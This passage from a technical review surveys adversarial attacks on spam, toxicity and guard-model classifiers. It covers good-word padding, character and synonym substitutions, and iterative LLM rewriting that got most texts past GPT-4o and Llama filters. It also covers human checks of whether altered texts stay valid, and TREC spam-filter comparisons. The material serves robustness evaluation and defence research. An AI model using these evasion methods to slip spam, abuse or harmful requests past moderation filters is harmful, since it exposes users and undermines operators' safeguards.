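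Leong also tried to adjust the classifiers after an alarm, without new labels, by giving more weight to the older labelled texts that most resembled the new ones. This failed for three of the four classifiers because the old and new texts were so easy to tell apart that no old text counted as similar and every weight fell to its minimum. Reducing each text's representation to 32 numbers helped in the two cases Leong reports for a change over time. Fomin's datasets were nearly as easy to tell apart, which suggests a similar correction would work poorly there too.

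To estimate a guard model's mistakes more directly, Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft trained or prompted a second model to predict whether each verdict was correct. They tested it on a dataset that had supplied none of its training or prompt examples. With ten examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 correctly judged 84% of the verdicts of Granite Guardian, a guard model that was itself right only 58% of the time. The improvement was smaller for two stronger guard models, and for Qwen3Guard this version of the method did better on only 6 of the 13 datasets than the assumption that every verdict was correct.

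When there are only two labels, predicting whether a known verdict is correct is the same as predicting the label. GPT-5.4 was therefore acting as a second, more accurate filter, and its estimates fail wherever it misjudges the text. Leaving out a dataset kept its texts out of the ten examples but not out of GPT-5.4's training data, which may well have included public benchmarks. An operator allowed to inspect messages can avoid both problems by having people label a random sample of recent traffic. The sample has to include messages that the filter passed, since those include any successful evasions.

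## Attack experiments on benchmark texts

An operator who labels a sample of recent traffic will find some successful evasions, but won't learn what senders could have got past the filter with more effort. To study this, researchers take texts from a benchmark, alter them to try to make a classifier give the wrong verdict, and measure how often this works and how much effort it takes.

### The usual experiment

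Most attack experiments follow the same steps:

1. Run a classifier on the benchmark's test texts.
2. Keep the texts that it classifies correctly.
3. Alter each of these texts within set limits, such as a maximum number of changed words or of queries to the classifier.
4. Report the attack success rate, which is the share of these texts that the classifier gets wrong after the alteration, and the average number of changes or queries.

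Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) explain the second step in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. If a classifier gets a text wrong before the attack, an error afterwards may reflect poor ability rather than poor robustness.

The attack success rate leaves out spam that the filter misses even when unaltered, so it differs from the total share of spam that gets through. If a filter misses a share m of unaltered spam and the attack succeeds on a share a of the rest, the total share that gets through is m + (1 − m)a. A filter with m = 20% and a = 10% lets through 28% of the spam. One with m = 2% and a = 15% lets through only about 17%, although its attack success rate is higher.

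### Adding legitimate words to spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words typical of legitimate email a spammer must add to a message to get it past a filter. They tested a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate email, and a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the weights together to fit the training labels. Both filters add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the total with a threshold.

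The training data were 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter flagged 10% of legitimate messages, which is far more than most people would tolerate. Lowd and Meek attribute part of that rate to labelling errors. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to evade.

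They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would therefore get about half of the blocked spam through.

A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words will help a message get past it. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Common English words helped, but the spammer would have needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. A spammer who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed even fewer words.

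| How the spammer finds the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts from public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Testing words until enough of them help | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Testing words to find the most helpful | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, so an ordinary benchmark would rank it higher. But it gave a few words very large negative weights, and a spammer who could find them by sending test messages needed only nine to evade the filter. Without test messages, a spammer needed more words against this filter than against naive Bayes. Which filter is more robust therefore depends on whether spammers can test their drafts.

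The number of test messages worth sending also depends on how much mail the filter protects. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million emails delivered, while even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

In a further experiment, Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words to each spam message from lists of 1,000 words that help spam get past the filters. This cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% to 87%, and the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. Retraining the filters on these altered messages restored their performance almost completely. But the spammer in this test kept using words chosen against the old filter, so the result shows that retraining can make a known list useless but doesn't show how long a spammer would need to find a new one. Lowd and Meek "assume (and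 hope!)" that retraining is faster than finding a new list.

### Where the word weights come from

These word counts measure how many words a spammer must add to get a message past the filter. Suppose a naive Bayes filter flags every message that scores 0 or more, a spam message scores +6, and each added word lowers the score by 0.5. After twelve words the score is exactly 0, so the filter still flags the message. The thirteenth word lowers the score to −0.5, and the message gets through.

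The contribution of −0.5 comes from the training data. In naive Bayes, the weight of a word w is

weight(w) = ln [P(w | spam) / P(w | ham)]

where the two probabilities are the shares of spam and ham messages that contain the word. A word found in 1% of the spam and 1.65% of the ham has a weight of ln(1/1.65), or −0.5. The table keeps the spam and the message's starting score fixed and changes only the ham.

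| Share of spam with the word | Share of ham with the word | Weight | Added words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1% | 1.65% | −0.5 | 13 |
| 1% | 5% | −1.6 | 4 |

A result such as "13 added words" on Enron-Spam therefore depends on the legitimate mail in the corpus as well as on the filter's design. Colleagues' names and energy-trading terms are probably common in that mail and rare in the spam. A few such words could outweigh a lot of sales talk in a filter trained on Enron-Spam, but they would do little against a filter trained on a hospital's mail.

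Public corpora can also give a simulated attacker more information than a real one would have. Anyone can count the words in Enron's legitimate mail, but a spammer can't read the private mail that trained Hotmail's filter. Lowd and Meek's spammer had to choose words using substitute texts, and the choice of text made a large difference even though the filters and their training mail stayed the same. With words chosen by comparing Reuters news articles with spam, the spammer had to add 112 words to get past the naive Bayes filter and 735 to get past the maximum entropy filter. With words chosen from posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, the numbers were 257 and 149.

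A more varied corpus reduces the influence of one company's vocabulary. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which Webb and colleagues tested four filters on about a million messages from several public and private collections. The filters were up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 75% when the researchers mixed portions of legitimate messages into the spam.

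### Changing characters and words

In a neural classifier, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so an attacker can't simply add up a list of weights. The four broad categories of attack on these classifiers are changing characters within words, replacing words with similar ones, padding the text with harmless material, and rewriting it altogether.

In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) combined character changes with padding. They identified words associated with toxicity from a separate set of labelled comments, and altered the test comments without querying the classifiers.

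| Classifier | Toxic Wikipedia comments caught, before and after | Offensive tweets caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 82.2% to 34.4% | 62.1% to 24.6% |
| fastText | 90.2% to 48.5% | 63.3% to 35.0% |
| ELMo | 88.7% to 56.9% | 59.6% to 35.0% |
| BERT | 91.4% to 59.7% | 72.1% to 34.2% |

BERT, a neural language model from 2018, was the best of the four on unaltered texts. Character changes caused most of its drop in performance. On the Wikipedia comments, its detection rate was 60.8% when only the characters changed and 88.2% when the comments were only padded. Training BERT on texts altered in the same way raised its detection rate under the combined attack to 76.5%. But this training used the attacker's word list, and Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could easily change the list.

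They also note that the users who wrote the comments and tweets had no toxicity filter to get past, so they had no reason to hide their abuse. The original test texts, on which BERT did so well, contain little deliberately disguised abuse.

Classifiers with similar accuracy on unaltered text can differ widely under attack. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports a word-replacement attack on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. On Wikipedia comments, BERT was 78% accurate before the attack and RoBERTa 80%, but the attack succeeded on 67.9% of texts for BERT and 32.6% for RoBERTa. The paper attributes this to a difference in architecture. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the attack's success rates were much closer, at 69.1% for BERT and 60.8% for RoBERTa. Only one model of each kind was trained per dataset, so the gap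 on Wikipedia comments is weak evidence that RoBERTa is generally twice as hard to evade.

Larger models aren't reliably more robust. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on Enron-Spam and attacked them by adding short strings to the emails. Before the attack, the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) was 98% accurate and the largest (11.6 billion) was 99% accurate. Yet the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

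Success rates also rose smoothly as Howe and colleagues gave the attack more computation, even against classifiers that had been through adversarial training, which is training on attacked texts with their correct labels. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the success rate still rose. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with much larger models. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the attacker's computation is also reported, because an attacker using more could have achieved a higher rate.

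### When a language model rewrites the message

Newer language models are much harder to mislead with small edits. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024, to classify spam and abuse without any special training. An older attack that makes minor changes succeeded on at most about 1% of the texts. A tester who used only this attack would have judged both classifiers nearly immune.

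Sultana and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each message. After every attempt, the attack used the classifier's verdict and a score for similarity to the original to revise the text, with up to eight rounds of feedback.

| Texts | GPT-4o, small edits | GPT-4o, rewriting | Llama, small edits | Llama, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 1.0% | 51.5% | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| A second spam collection | 0.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
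| Hateful or offensive tweets | 0.0% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% |

The rates for SMS spam and Wikipedia comments are consistent with samples of roughly 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two attacks is far too large to be due to chance. The results show that a classifier's resistance to old attacks is weak evidence of its resistance to newer ones, though they are not estimates for the language models of late 2026.

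Some of the successes may not be real evasions. In a version of the attack on Llama that used fewer resources, Sultana and colleagues found that many rewritten spam messages were much shorter and kept only fragments of the original. These messages still scored high on the similarity check, which relied on Llama itself.

The full attack cost an average of 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, or roughly 14 cents per success at the 51.5% success rate on SMS spam. That cost is negligible if the spammer can send the same rewritten message a million times. If the operator blocks repeated messages and every message needs its own rewrite, a million successes would cost about $136,000.

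### What real attackers need

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that we learn little about security from most attack research, partly because it uses the wrong texts. They list 11 earlier attack papers, three of which included a dataset of fake news or hate speech. The others used only tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or sorting news by topic, and nobody has much reason to disguise the topic of a news story.

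They also object to the assumptions about attackers:

- Many attacks use the classifier's confidence scores, but someone posting an insult usually sees only whether the site accepted it.
- Many need hundreds of queries for one text, which would be slow and conspicuous.
- Many require knowledge of language technology that the average abuser lacks.
- Most try to keep the alterations hard to notice, a restriction that Gilmer and colleagues had already criticised.

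In one example from Chen and colleagues, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms turns a vulgar sentence into near nonsense. A cruder attack adds a stray space and some friendly words, and the vulgarity remains readable. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, but they rank fluency below getting past the filter and keeping the meaning.

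Advbench, a collection of ten datasets covering misinformation, fake reviews, toxic language, spam and leaks of sensitive information, was assembled to replace the usual test sets. (It is unrelated to AdvBench, the list of harmful requests used to test guard models.) The experiments used BERT models trained on each dataset and seven attack settings, six from earlier research and one new one that combines character changes with padding. The attacks had access only to the models' final classifications.

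| Dataset | Unwanted texts | Average length in words | Attack success rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNews | Satirical news | 647 | 1.2–30.6% |
| LUN | Unreliable news | 499 | 0.1–7.2% |
| Enron-Spam | Spam | 312 | 0.0–6.5% |
| SpamAssassin | Spam | 309 | 0.0–2.2% |
| Amazon-LB | Unverified reviews | 100 | 9.0–43.0% |
| CGFake | Machine-written reviews | 67 | 18.2–97.2% |
| Jigsaw | Toxic comments | 58 | 12.5–64.2% |
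| FAS | Sensitive information | 29 | 17.4–92.4% |
| EDENCE | Sensitive information | 22 | 22.9–90.3% |
| Davidson and colleagues' tweets | Hateful or offensive language | 14 | 9.9–85.4% |

Attacks generally did better on short texts. This makes sense because one or two words may determine how a 14-word tweet is classified, whereas a 300-word email still contains plenty of evidence after a few changes. But the experiment doesn't separate length from subject, since all the long texts are news or email. A tester could separate them by cutting the same emails to different lengths and attacking each version.

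The limits on alterations also differed. In Chen and colleagues' own attack, tweets received 180 copies of a friendly word, which made a typical tweet about 14 times as long. Emails received only 40 extra symbols, about an eighth of their length. The 6.5% success rate on Enron-Spam therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would detect spam if the spammer could add unlimited text. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who didn't query the filter, needed to add more than 100 words.

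The low rates on the spam datasets may also be partly due to how the datasets were compiled. BERT was 99.7% accurate on the unaltered Enron-Spam texts, whose ham and spam come from different sources. If the classifier recognised the source from clues spread throughout an email, changing a few words would leave most of those clues in place, and the attack would fail. The same classifier could be much easier to evade on mail whose source doesn't reveal whether it is spam.

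Advbench gets closer to the subjects that filters deal with, but researchers had already been using its collections (Enron-Spam, SpamAssassin, the Wikipedia comments and the tweets) for years. The new element is the attack. On Enron-Spam, Chen and colleagues' crude method succeeded more often than the most successful of the older attacks, a sophisticated method that worked on only 1.4% of the emails. It also used fewer queries, an average of 57 per email compared with 2,955.

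### Reporting errors by type and degree of change

A single attack success rate combines light and heavy alterations and covers only one kind of attack. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, propose a more detailed report and provide a toolkit, RobTest, to produce it. RobTest makes eight types of change:

- Within words, it adds typing errors, characters that look alike, and spellings that sound alike.
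- It replaces words with synonyms, with other words that fit the context, or with different grammatical forms.
- It rearranges sentences or appends irrelevant text.

For each type of alteration, RobTest alters texts to several degrees and scores the classifier separately at each degree. The demonstration used 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, with at least 100 altered versions of every text at each degree. RobTest reports the average share of versions that the classifier labels correctly and a worst-case score, the share of texts for which it labels every version correctly.

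The average score can be much higher than the worst-case score. If each of 100 versions of a text has an independent 2% chance of fooling the classifier, the average score is 98%, but the classifier labels all 100 versions correctly for only 13% of texts (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13). In the demonstration, a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews tolerated very light typing errors on average, but its worst-case score was much lower. The average is closer to what happens when someone makes an honest typing error, while the worst case is closer to what happens when someone keeps trying until a message gets through.

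Altering the words that most influenced the classifier lowered the average score more than altering words at random, but random changes lowered the worst-case score more, probably because they covered a wider range of versions. RobTest's worst-case score is only the worst result among the versions it tried.

To summarise the results for one type of change, RobTest combines the scores θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ, ordered from the heaviest alterations to the lightest:

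V₁ = θ₁, and Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ for t = 2, …, n

Suppose the scores are 10% for heavy changes, 40% for moderate ones and 80% for light ones. With β = 0.5, the value used in the demonstration, the running result goes from 10% to 25% to 52.5%. The score for light changes gets half the total weight. It counts most because a lightly altered text is more likely to keep its original meaning, so a failure on it is more likely to be real.

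The paper recommends a smaller β for high-stakes uses, on the grounds that it gives more weight to heavy alterations, but in the formula a smaller β gives them less weight. With β = 0.8, heavy alterations count for more and the result in the example drops to 28.8%. An operator worried about determined abusers would do better to use the separate scores than the summary.

Degree of change is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Pasting the same word 180 times changes most of a tweet and takes a few seconds, while finding the one synonym that makes a classifier mislabel the text may take hundreds of queries. The detailed report would be more useful for security if it listed the number of queries with each score.

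### Fixed alterations and adaptive attacks

The easiest test applies the same prepared changes to every message, regardless of the classifier's output. Hummel and colleagues did this with a few texts from the SMS Spam Collection, using mild character substitutions, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. None of the spam messages they show changed from spam to ham. One that the classifier had originally missed was detected, because the substitutions raised its spam probability from near 0 to near 1. The classifier missed it again when they normalised the text before classification.

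Hummel and colleagues rightly decline to call the classifier robust on this evidence. By contrast, the rewriting attack on GPT-4o used each verdict to revise its next attempt and succeeded on about half of its messages, which came from the same collection. The two attacks targeted different classifiers, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the feedback helped.

Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that looked strong on fixed tests.

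A defence that works against one type of attack can fail against another. Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a published defence that looks for unusual word replacements and tries to undo them. On the tweets, it corrected the classification for 85% to 88% of the successful evasions produced by two word-replacement attacks, but for only 1% to 13% of those produced by character changes, with or without padding. A developer who had tested the defence only on the word-replacement attacks would have greatly overestimated its protection against ordinary misspellings.

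## Whether altered texts keep their meaning and label

An attack success rate counts every changed verdict as a success, even when the new verdict is correct for the altered text. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, give the example of an automatic attack that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in the film review "the acting is amateurish". The classifier changed its verdict from negative to positive, as most readers would. Several research teams have asked people to read the altered texts to find out how often this happens.

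### From changed verdicts to valid evasions

Suppose an attack changes a classifier's output on 800 of 1,000 texts, for an attack success rate of 80%. Raters then read the 800 altered texts and find that the original label is still correct for 480 (60%). Only these 480 are confirmed as valid evasions, so the attack's demonstrated success rate is 48% (0.8 × 0.6).

This 48% is a lower bound on the share of texts an attacker could alter successfully, and the true share could be as high as 100%. Most of these attacks stop as soon as the verdict changes, so on the other 320 texts the attack stopped at an invalid alteration. A search that rejected invalid alterations and kept going might have found valid ones for some of them. A better search might also have succeeded on the 200 texts where this attack failed.

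The bound can be no more accurate than the ratings it is based on, and raters usually read only a sample of the altered texts. If they read 50 of the 800 altered texts and 30 keep their label, the 95% interval for the share that keep it runs from about 46% to 74%. The demonstrated success rate is then between 37% and 59%.

### Reviews that change their sentiment

Most of the rating studies use reviews, which a classifier sorts into positive and negative. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested six attacks and had people rate the best three, using 50 altered restaurant reviews for each attack and setting. Raters judged whether each altered review was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it read and what its sentiment was. They recognised the sentiment of 86% of the unaltered reviews. At the stronger setting, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 97% to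 about 75%, they recognised the original sentiment in 69% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, 57% of those altered by HotFlip and 33% of those altered by TYC.

Xu and colleagues conclude that all the methods preserve sentiment less often when they fool the classifier more often, but the ratings don't show this clearly. HotFlip's reviews kept their sentiment more often at the stronger setting than at the weaker one (57% against 44%), though with 50 reviews in each group the difference could be due to chance. The ratings show that many of the successful attacks at both settings were invalid.

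*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger survey of 378 raters, which covered nine word-replacement attacks and more than 3,000 texts from three review datasets. Each rater first read five altered and five unaltered reviews of up to 50 words, without knowing which were which. For each review, they chose a sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it.

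| Attack | Original label kept | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55% | 51% |
| CLARE | 55% | 56% |
| PSO | 64% | 69% |
| BERTAttack | 71% | 64% |
| PWWS | 75% | 66% |
| FGA | 84% | 47% |
| TextFooler | 86% | 62% |
| Kuleshov | 87% | 64% |
| IGA | 88% | 59% |
| All nine attacks | 72% | 60% |
| Unaltered reviews | 89% | 21% |

Raters disagreed with the dataset's labels on 28% of the altered reviews, but they also disagreed on 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks didn't cause all of the disagreement. If each altered review either kept or reversed its sentiment, and raters misjudge 11% of both kinds, then about 78% of the altered reviews kept their sentiment. This is because 0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.11 is roughly 0.72, the share of altered reviews on which raters agreed with the dataset.

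BAE and CLARE did worst at keeping the label, but raters suspected their texts less often than those of most other attacks. Both methods use a language model to find words that fit the surrounding sentence, but a word that fits can still reverse the meaning, so a text can read naturally and no longer match its label. In one TCAB example, BAE changed "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole" to "satisfied with the movie as a whole".

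### Abuse that stays abusive

TCAB contains 1.5 million successful attacks, which Asthana and colleagues generated with twelve methods against three neural classifiers. It covers three sentiment datasets and three abuse datasets, including the Wikipedia comments, Civil Comments and the tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues. People scored the sentiment or toxicity of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5, with five raters per text.

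Overall, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The share was between 48% and 52% on the sentiment datasets and about 81% on all three abuse datasets, probably in part because abusive comments often contain several insults, so they stay abusive when one is altered. An attack on a Wikipedia comment fooled the classifier by changing "moron" to "moon", but the comment went on to say that its readers had small brains or none.

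The scoring also affected the comparison. Asthana and colleagues attacked only abusive comments in the abuse datasets, so a rater who called everything toxic would have agreed with every original label, whereas one who called every review positive would have agreed with only some. On reviews, they counted a middle score of 3 as a lost label. Dyrmishi and colleagues made people choose between positive and negative, so an undecided rater would pick the original label about half the time. This difference may explain part of the large gap between the studies. TextFooler's reviews kept their label 86% of the time in Dyrmishi and colleagues' 2023 survey but only 41% and 43% of the time on TCAB's two film-review datasets. TCAB's raters didn't score unaltered texts, so its two figures have no baseline.

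Applying the correction to TCAB's Wikipedia comments changes which attack looks strongest.

| Attack | What it changes | Attack success rate | Still abusive | Demonstrated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 79% | 84% | 66% |
| VIPER | Characters, to lookalikes | 66% | 87% | 57% |
| BAE | Words | 61% | 79% | 48% |

Raters read about 90 texts per attack, so DeepWordBug's lead over TextFooler is only suggestive. But ranking attacks by their uncorrected rates favours those that change the text's meaning.

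### What human filtering removed

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the AdvGLUE test set by applying 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including sentiment classification. Before its release, five people read each candidate text from eight of the automatic attacks. They kept a text only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label matched the original. Wang and colleagues did not apply this check to the other methods, which added distracting text or used examples written by people, because they considered the output of those methods already valid.

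The paper's summary overstates what the human raters found when it says that around 90% of the attacks' output changed the meaning or misled them. Programs had removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them, because the texts failed to fool two other models or because the attack had changed too much. A text that fools one classifier but not another may still be valid. Human review rejected roughly half to two thirds of the texts that people read, 30% to 40% because too few raters agreed and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

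Even this figure is probably too high for the attacks' output as a whole. If an alteration reverses the meaning, good classifiers should all change their labels, so keeping only texts that fool several models raises the share of invalid ones. The agreement rule is also strict. If each rater independently picks the right label 89% of the time, as on the unaltered reviews above, about 10% of unaltered texts would fail it.

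Misspellings caused less confusion than replaced words. On the sentiment texts, chance-corrected agreement before the final filtering was 0.50 for TextBugger, which mainly introduces typing errors, and 0.20 to 0.24 for the attacks that replace words. This fits the TCAB results. It matters for spam and abuse because people often disguise such texts by altering the spelling.

The filtering makes AdvGLUE's labels more reliable, but its scores still aren't evasion rates. The language model ELECTRA averaged 93 points on the original tasks and 42 on AdvGLUE. Part of this drop occurred because Wang and colleagues had discarded the texts that failed to fool their own models.

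### Stricter limits on meaning and grammar

Another approach is to stop the attack from making invalid changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, first measured how well two word-replacement attacks preserved meaning. For each attack and dataset, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts. Raters saw the original and altered versions side by side and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The question asked about meaning rather than similarity because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words.

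Morris and colleagues wanted an average rating of at least 4 ("agree") on whether altered texts kept their meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from a method based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's.

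"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" tightened TextFooler's limits. Replacement words had to be much closer in meaning to the originals, the whole sentence had to stay closer to the original sentence, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The similarity thresholds came from asking people which changes preserved the meaning.

| Reviews | Meaning score, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
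|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 to 4.06 | 85.0% to 13.9% |
| Yelp businesses | 3.05 to 3.94 | 93.2% to 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes films | 3.37 to 4.18 | 86.6% to 10.6% |

Nearly all of the drop in attack success rates came from the limits on changes in meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed only the limit on replacement words, success rates rose to between 53% and 87% across five datasets. Removing only the grammar check raised them by less than two percentage points.

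Some of the successes lost when the attack was tightened may still have been valid, because preserving the meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving the label. A spammer who changes "free holiday" to "free phone" changes the meaning, but the message is still spam and may work just as well. The tightened attack would probably reject this change.

Morris and colleagues also tried a more thorough search, a genetic algorithm, under the same strict limits. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it succeeded on 12.0% of texts, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's simpler search, but it used about 160 times as many queries. The more thorough search therefore helped little when the attacker could only swap words for close synonyms. The comparison did not cover attackers who can rewrite whole sentences.

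### When a visible change matters

Most people can spot some of these alterations if they know to look for them. In the tests by Morris and colleagues, raters identified 57% of TextFooler's altered film reviews and wrongly suspected 19% of the unaltered ones. The 2023 survey found similar rates, 60% and 21%. The 60% figure may be higher than the attacks would normally cause, because more than a quarter of the ratings were of texts with 35% to 40% of their words changed, and raters were more suspicious of texts with more changes.

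Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks are impractical wherever people read the altered texts. They argue that spam, hate speech and fake news have to affect a human reader, and that a text that looks altered won't. Chen and colleagues and Gilmer and colleagues give different versions of the usual reply, that readers of spam and abuse tolerate odd spelling. Morris and colleagues add the case of an illegally copied document, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't care.

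The reply is right about much spam and abuse. Survey respondents judged whether a computer had altered the text, not whether they would buy the product or feel insulted. An insult with a zero in place of an "o" is visibly altered but still insulting. But this only means that an alteration can be valid even if readers notice it. It is still invalid if it removes the insult or leaves readers unable to tell what the advertisement is selling.

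An altered text may have to meet up to three separate requirements:

- The original label still holds.
- The message still works for its sender.
- The change goes unnoticed.

| Task | Does the label still hold? | Does the message still work? | Must the change go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | The opinion is the same | Usually no separate purpose | Only if the threat model says so |
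| Abuse | The comment is still abusive | The target understands the insult | Usually not |
| Advertising spam | The message is still unwanted bulk mail | Readers understand the offer and can respond | Usually not |
| Phishing | The message is still a deception | The victim believes it and acts | Yes, by the victim |
| Fake reviews and news | The text is still fake | Readers believe it | Yes, by readers |
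| Harmful requests to a language model | The request is still harmful | The model gives the harmful answer | Not by people, unless they review requests |

For advertising spam, keeping the label is almost no test of an altered message, because under the TREC definition even a scrambled advertisement remains spam if its sender mails it out indiscriminately. The important test is whether the advertisement can still sell anything. None of the five rating studies included spam or tested whether readers could act on a message, so their figures for reviews are poor estimates of how many altered spam messages would be useful to a spammer.

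For abuse, the label matches the sender's purpose much more closely, since a comment that readers still find toxic has probably done what its writer intended. TCAB's 81% is the most relevant of these results for abuse filters, although a general toxicity rating can fail to show that a particular threat or slur was lost.

Changes that readers tolerate, such as strange spelling, may still help a filter catch spam. Asthana and colleagues trained detectors to tell altered texts from unaltered ones, and the detectors were 91.7% accurate on average. They were trained and tested on the same attack methods, so this result applies only to known attacks.

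Grammar is a less dependable clue. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), an earlier paper also led by Dyrmishi, says that a grammar checker can easily detect texts with grammatical errors. In the 2023 survey, a grammar checker found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who compared them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

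The survey also reports that people were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors (44.6%) than of texts without them (73.0%). The answers were probably coded backwards. Participants answered whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" should have meant no errors. Read that way, the results show that people were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect.

### Fluent rewrites need a different check

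All five studies rated attacks from before 2022, most of which swap words or characters, so their figures can't be assumed to apply to messages that a newer language model has rewritten from start to finish. Such a model can easily produce natural sentences, so raters who look only for awkward wording may approve texts that no longer serve their original purpose. BAE and CLARE showed this problem on a small scale, as did some of Sultana and colleagues' rewritten spam messages.

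A better test for spam would have people read each rewrite without seeing the original and say what it offers and how they would respond. The tester could then compare their answers with the original message and check that the link or phone number still works.

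## Tests on private mail and on filters in use

Most of the experiments so far used public datasets, and many used classifiers that researchers built for the tests. A few studies tested filters in conditions closer to real use, either by running them on private mail or by sending messages to products that anyone can install.

### One public corpus and three private mailboxes

The TREC spam track of 2005 tested whether an artificial corpus can stand in for real mail. It compared 53 filters, 44 from the twelve participating groups and nine based on popular open-source programs. Participants ran their filters on the public corpus, which pairs Enron mail with disguised newer spam. They also submitted the filters themselves, so the owners of three private mailboxes could test them without releasing any mail. All the filters were final before participants received the public corpus, so nobody could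 tune a filter to it.

The mailboxes differed widely in size and share of spam. The Mr. X mailbox held 49,086 messages, 82% of them spam. S. B. held 7,006 and T. M. 170,201, with about 11% spam in each. Cormack and Lynam's preliminary analysis found that public and private results differed no more than the private results differed from one another, although they had predicted large anomalies in the public results.

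The table compares how 16 filters, each from a different developer, rank by AUC on each collection, based on the published scores. It gives Spearman's correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public corpus | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mr. X | | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| S. B. | | | 0.74 |

Filters' results on the public corpus correlate with their results on the private mailboxes about as well as the results on different mailboxes correlate with one another. But much of this correlation comes from the difference between good filters and poor ones. Among the eight filters that did best on the public corpus, the correlations with the mailboxes drop to 0.26, 0.65 and 0.54, so the public corpus was a weak guide to which good filter was best for a particular person.

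It was also a poor guide to how much spam a filter would miss. The next table shows the miss rates of those eight filters at the threshold where each flags 0.1% of ham.

| Filter | Public corpus | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression model (Jožef Stefan Institute) | 1.8% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| SpamAssassin, learning component only | 2.6% | 6.2% | 19.9% | 15.6% |
| CRM114 | 2.6% | 40.8% | 11.2% | 13.1% |
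| SpamProbe | 2.8% | 15.5% | 28.8% | 12.0% |
| Bogofilter | 3.4% | 3.9% | 31.0% | 19.9% |
| SpamGuru (IBM) | 3.6% | 5.7% | 15.5% | 5.4% |
| dbacl | 5.2% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 20.5% |
| SpamBayes | 6.9% | 6.5% | 40.5% | 17.4% |

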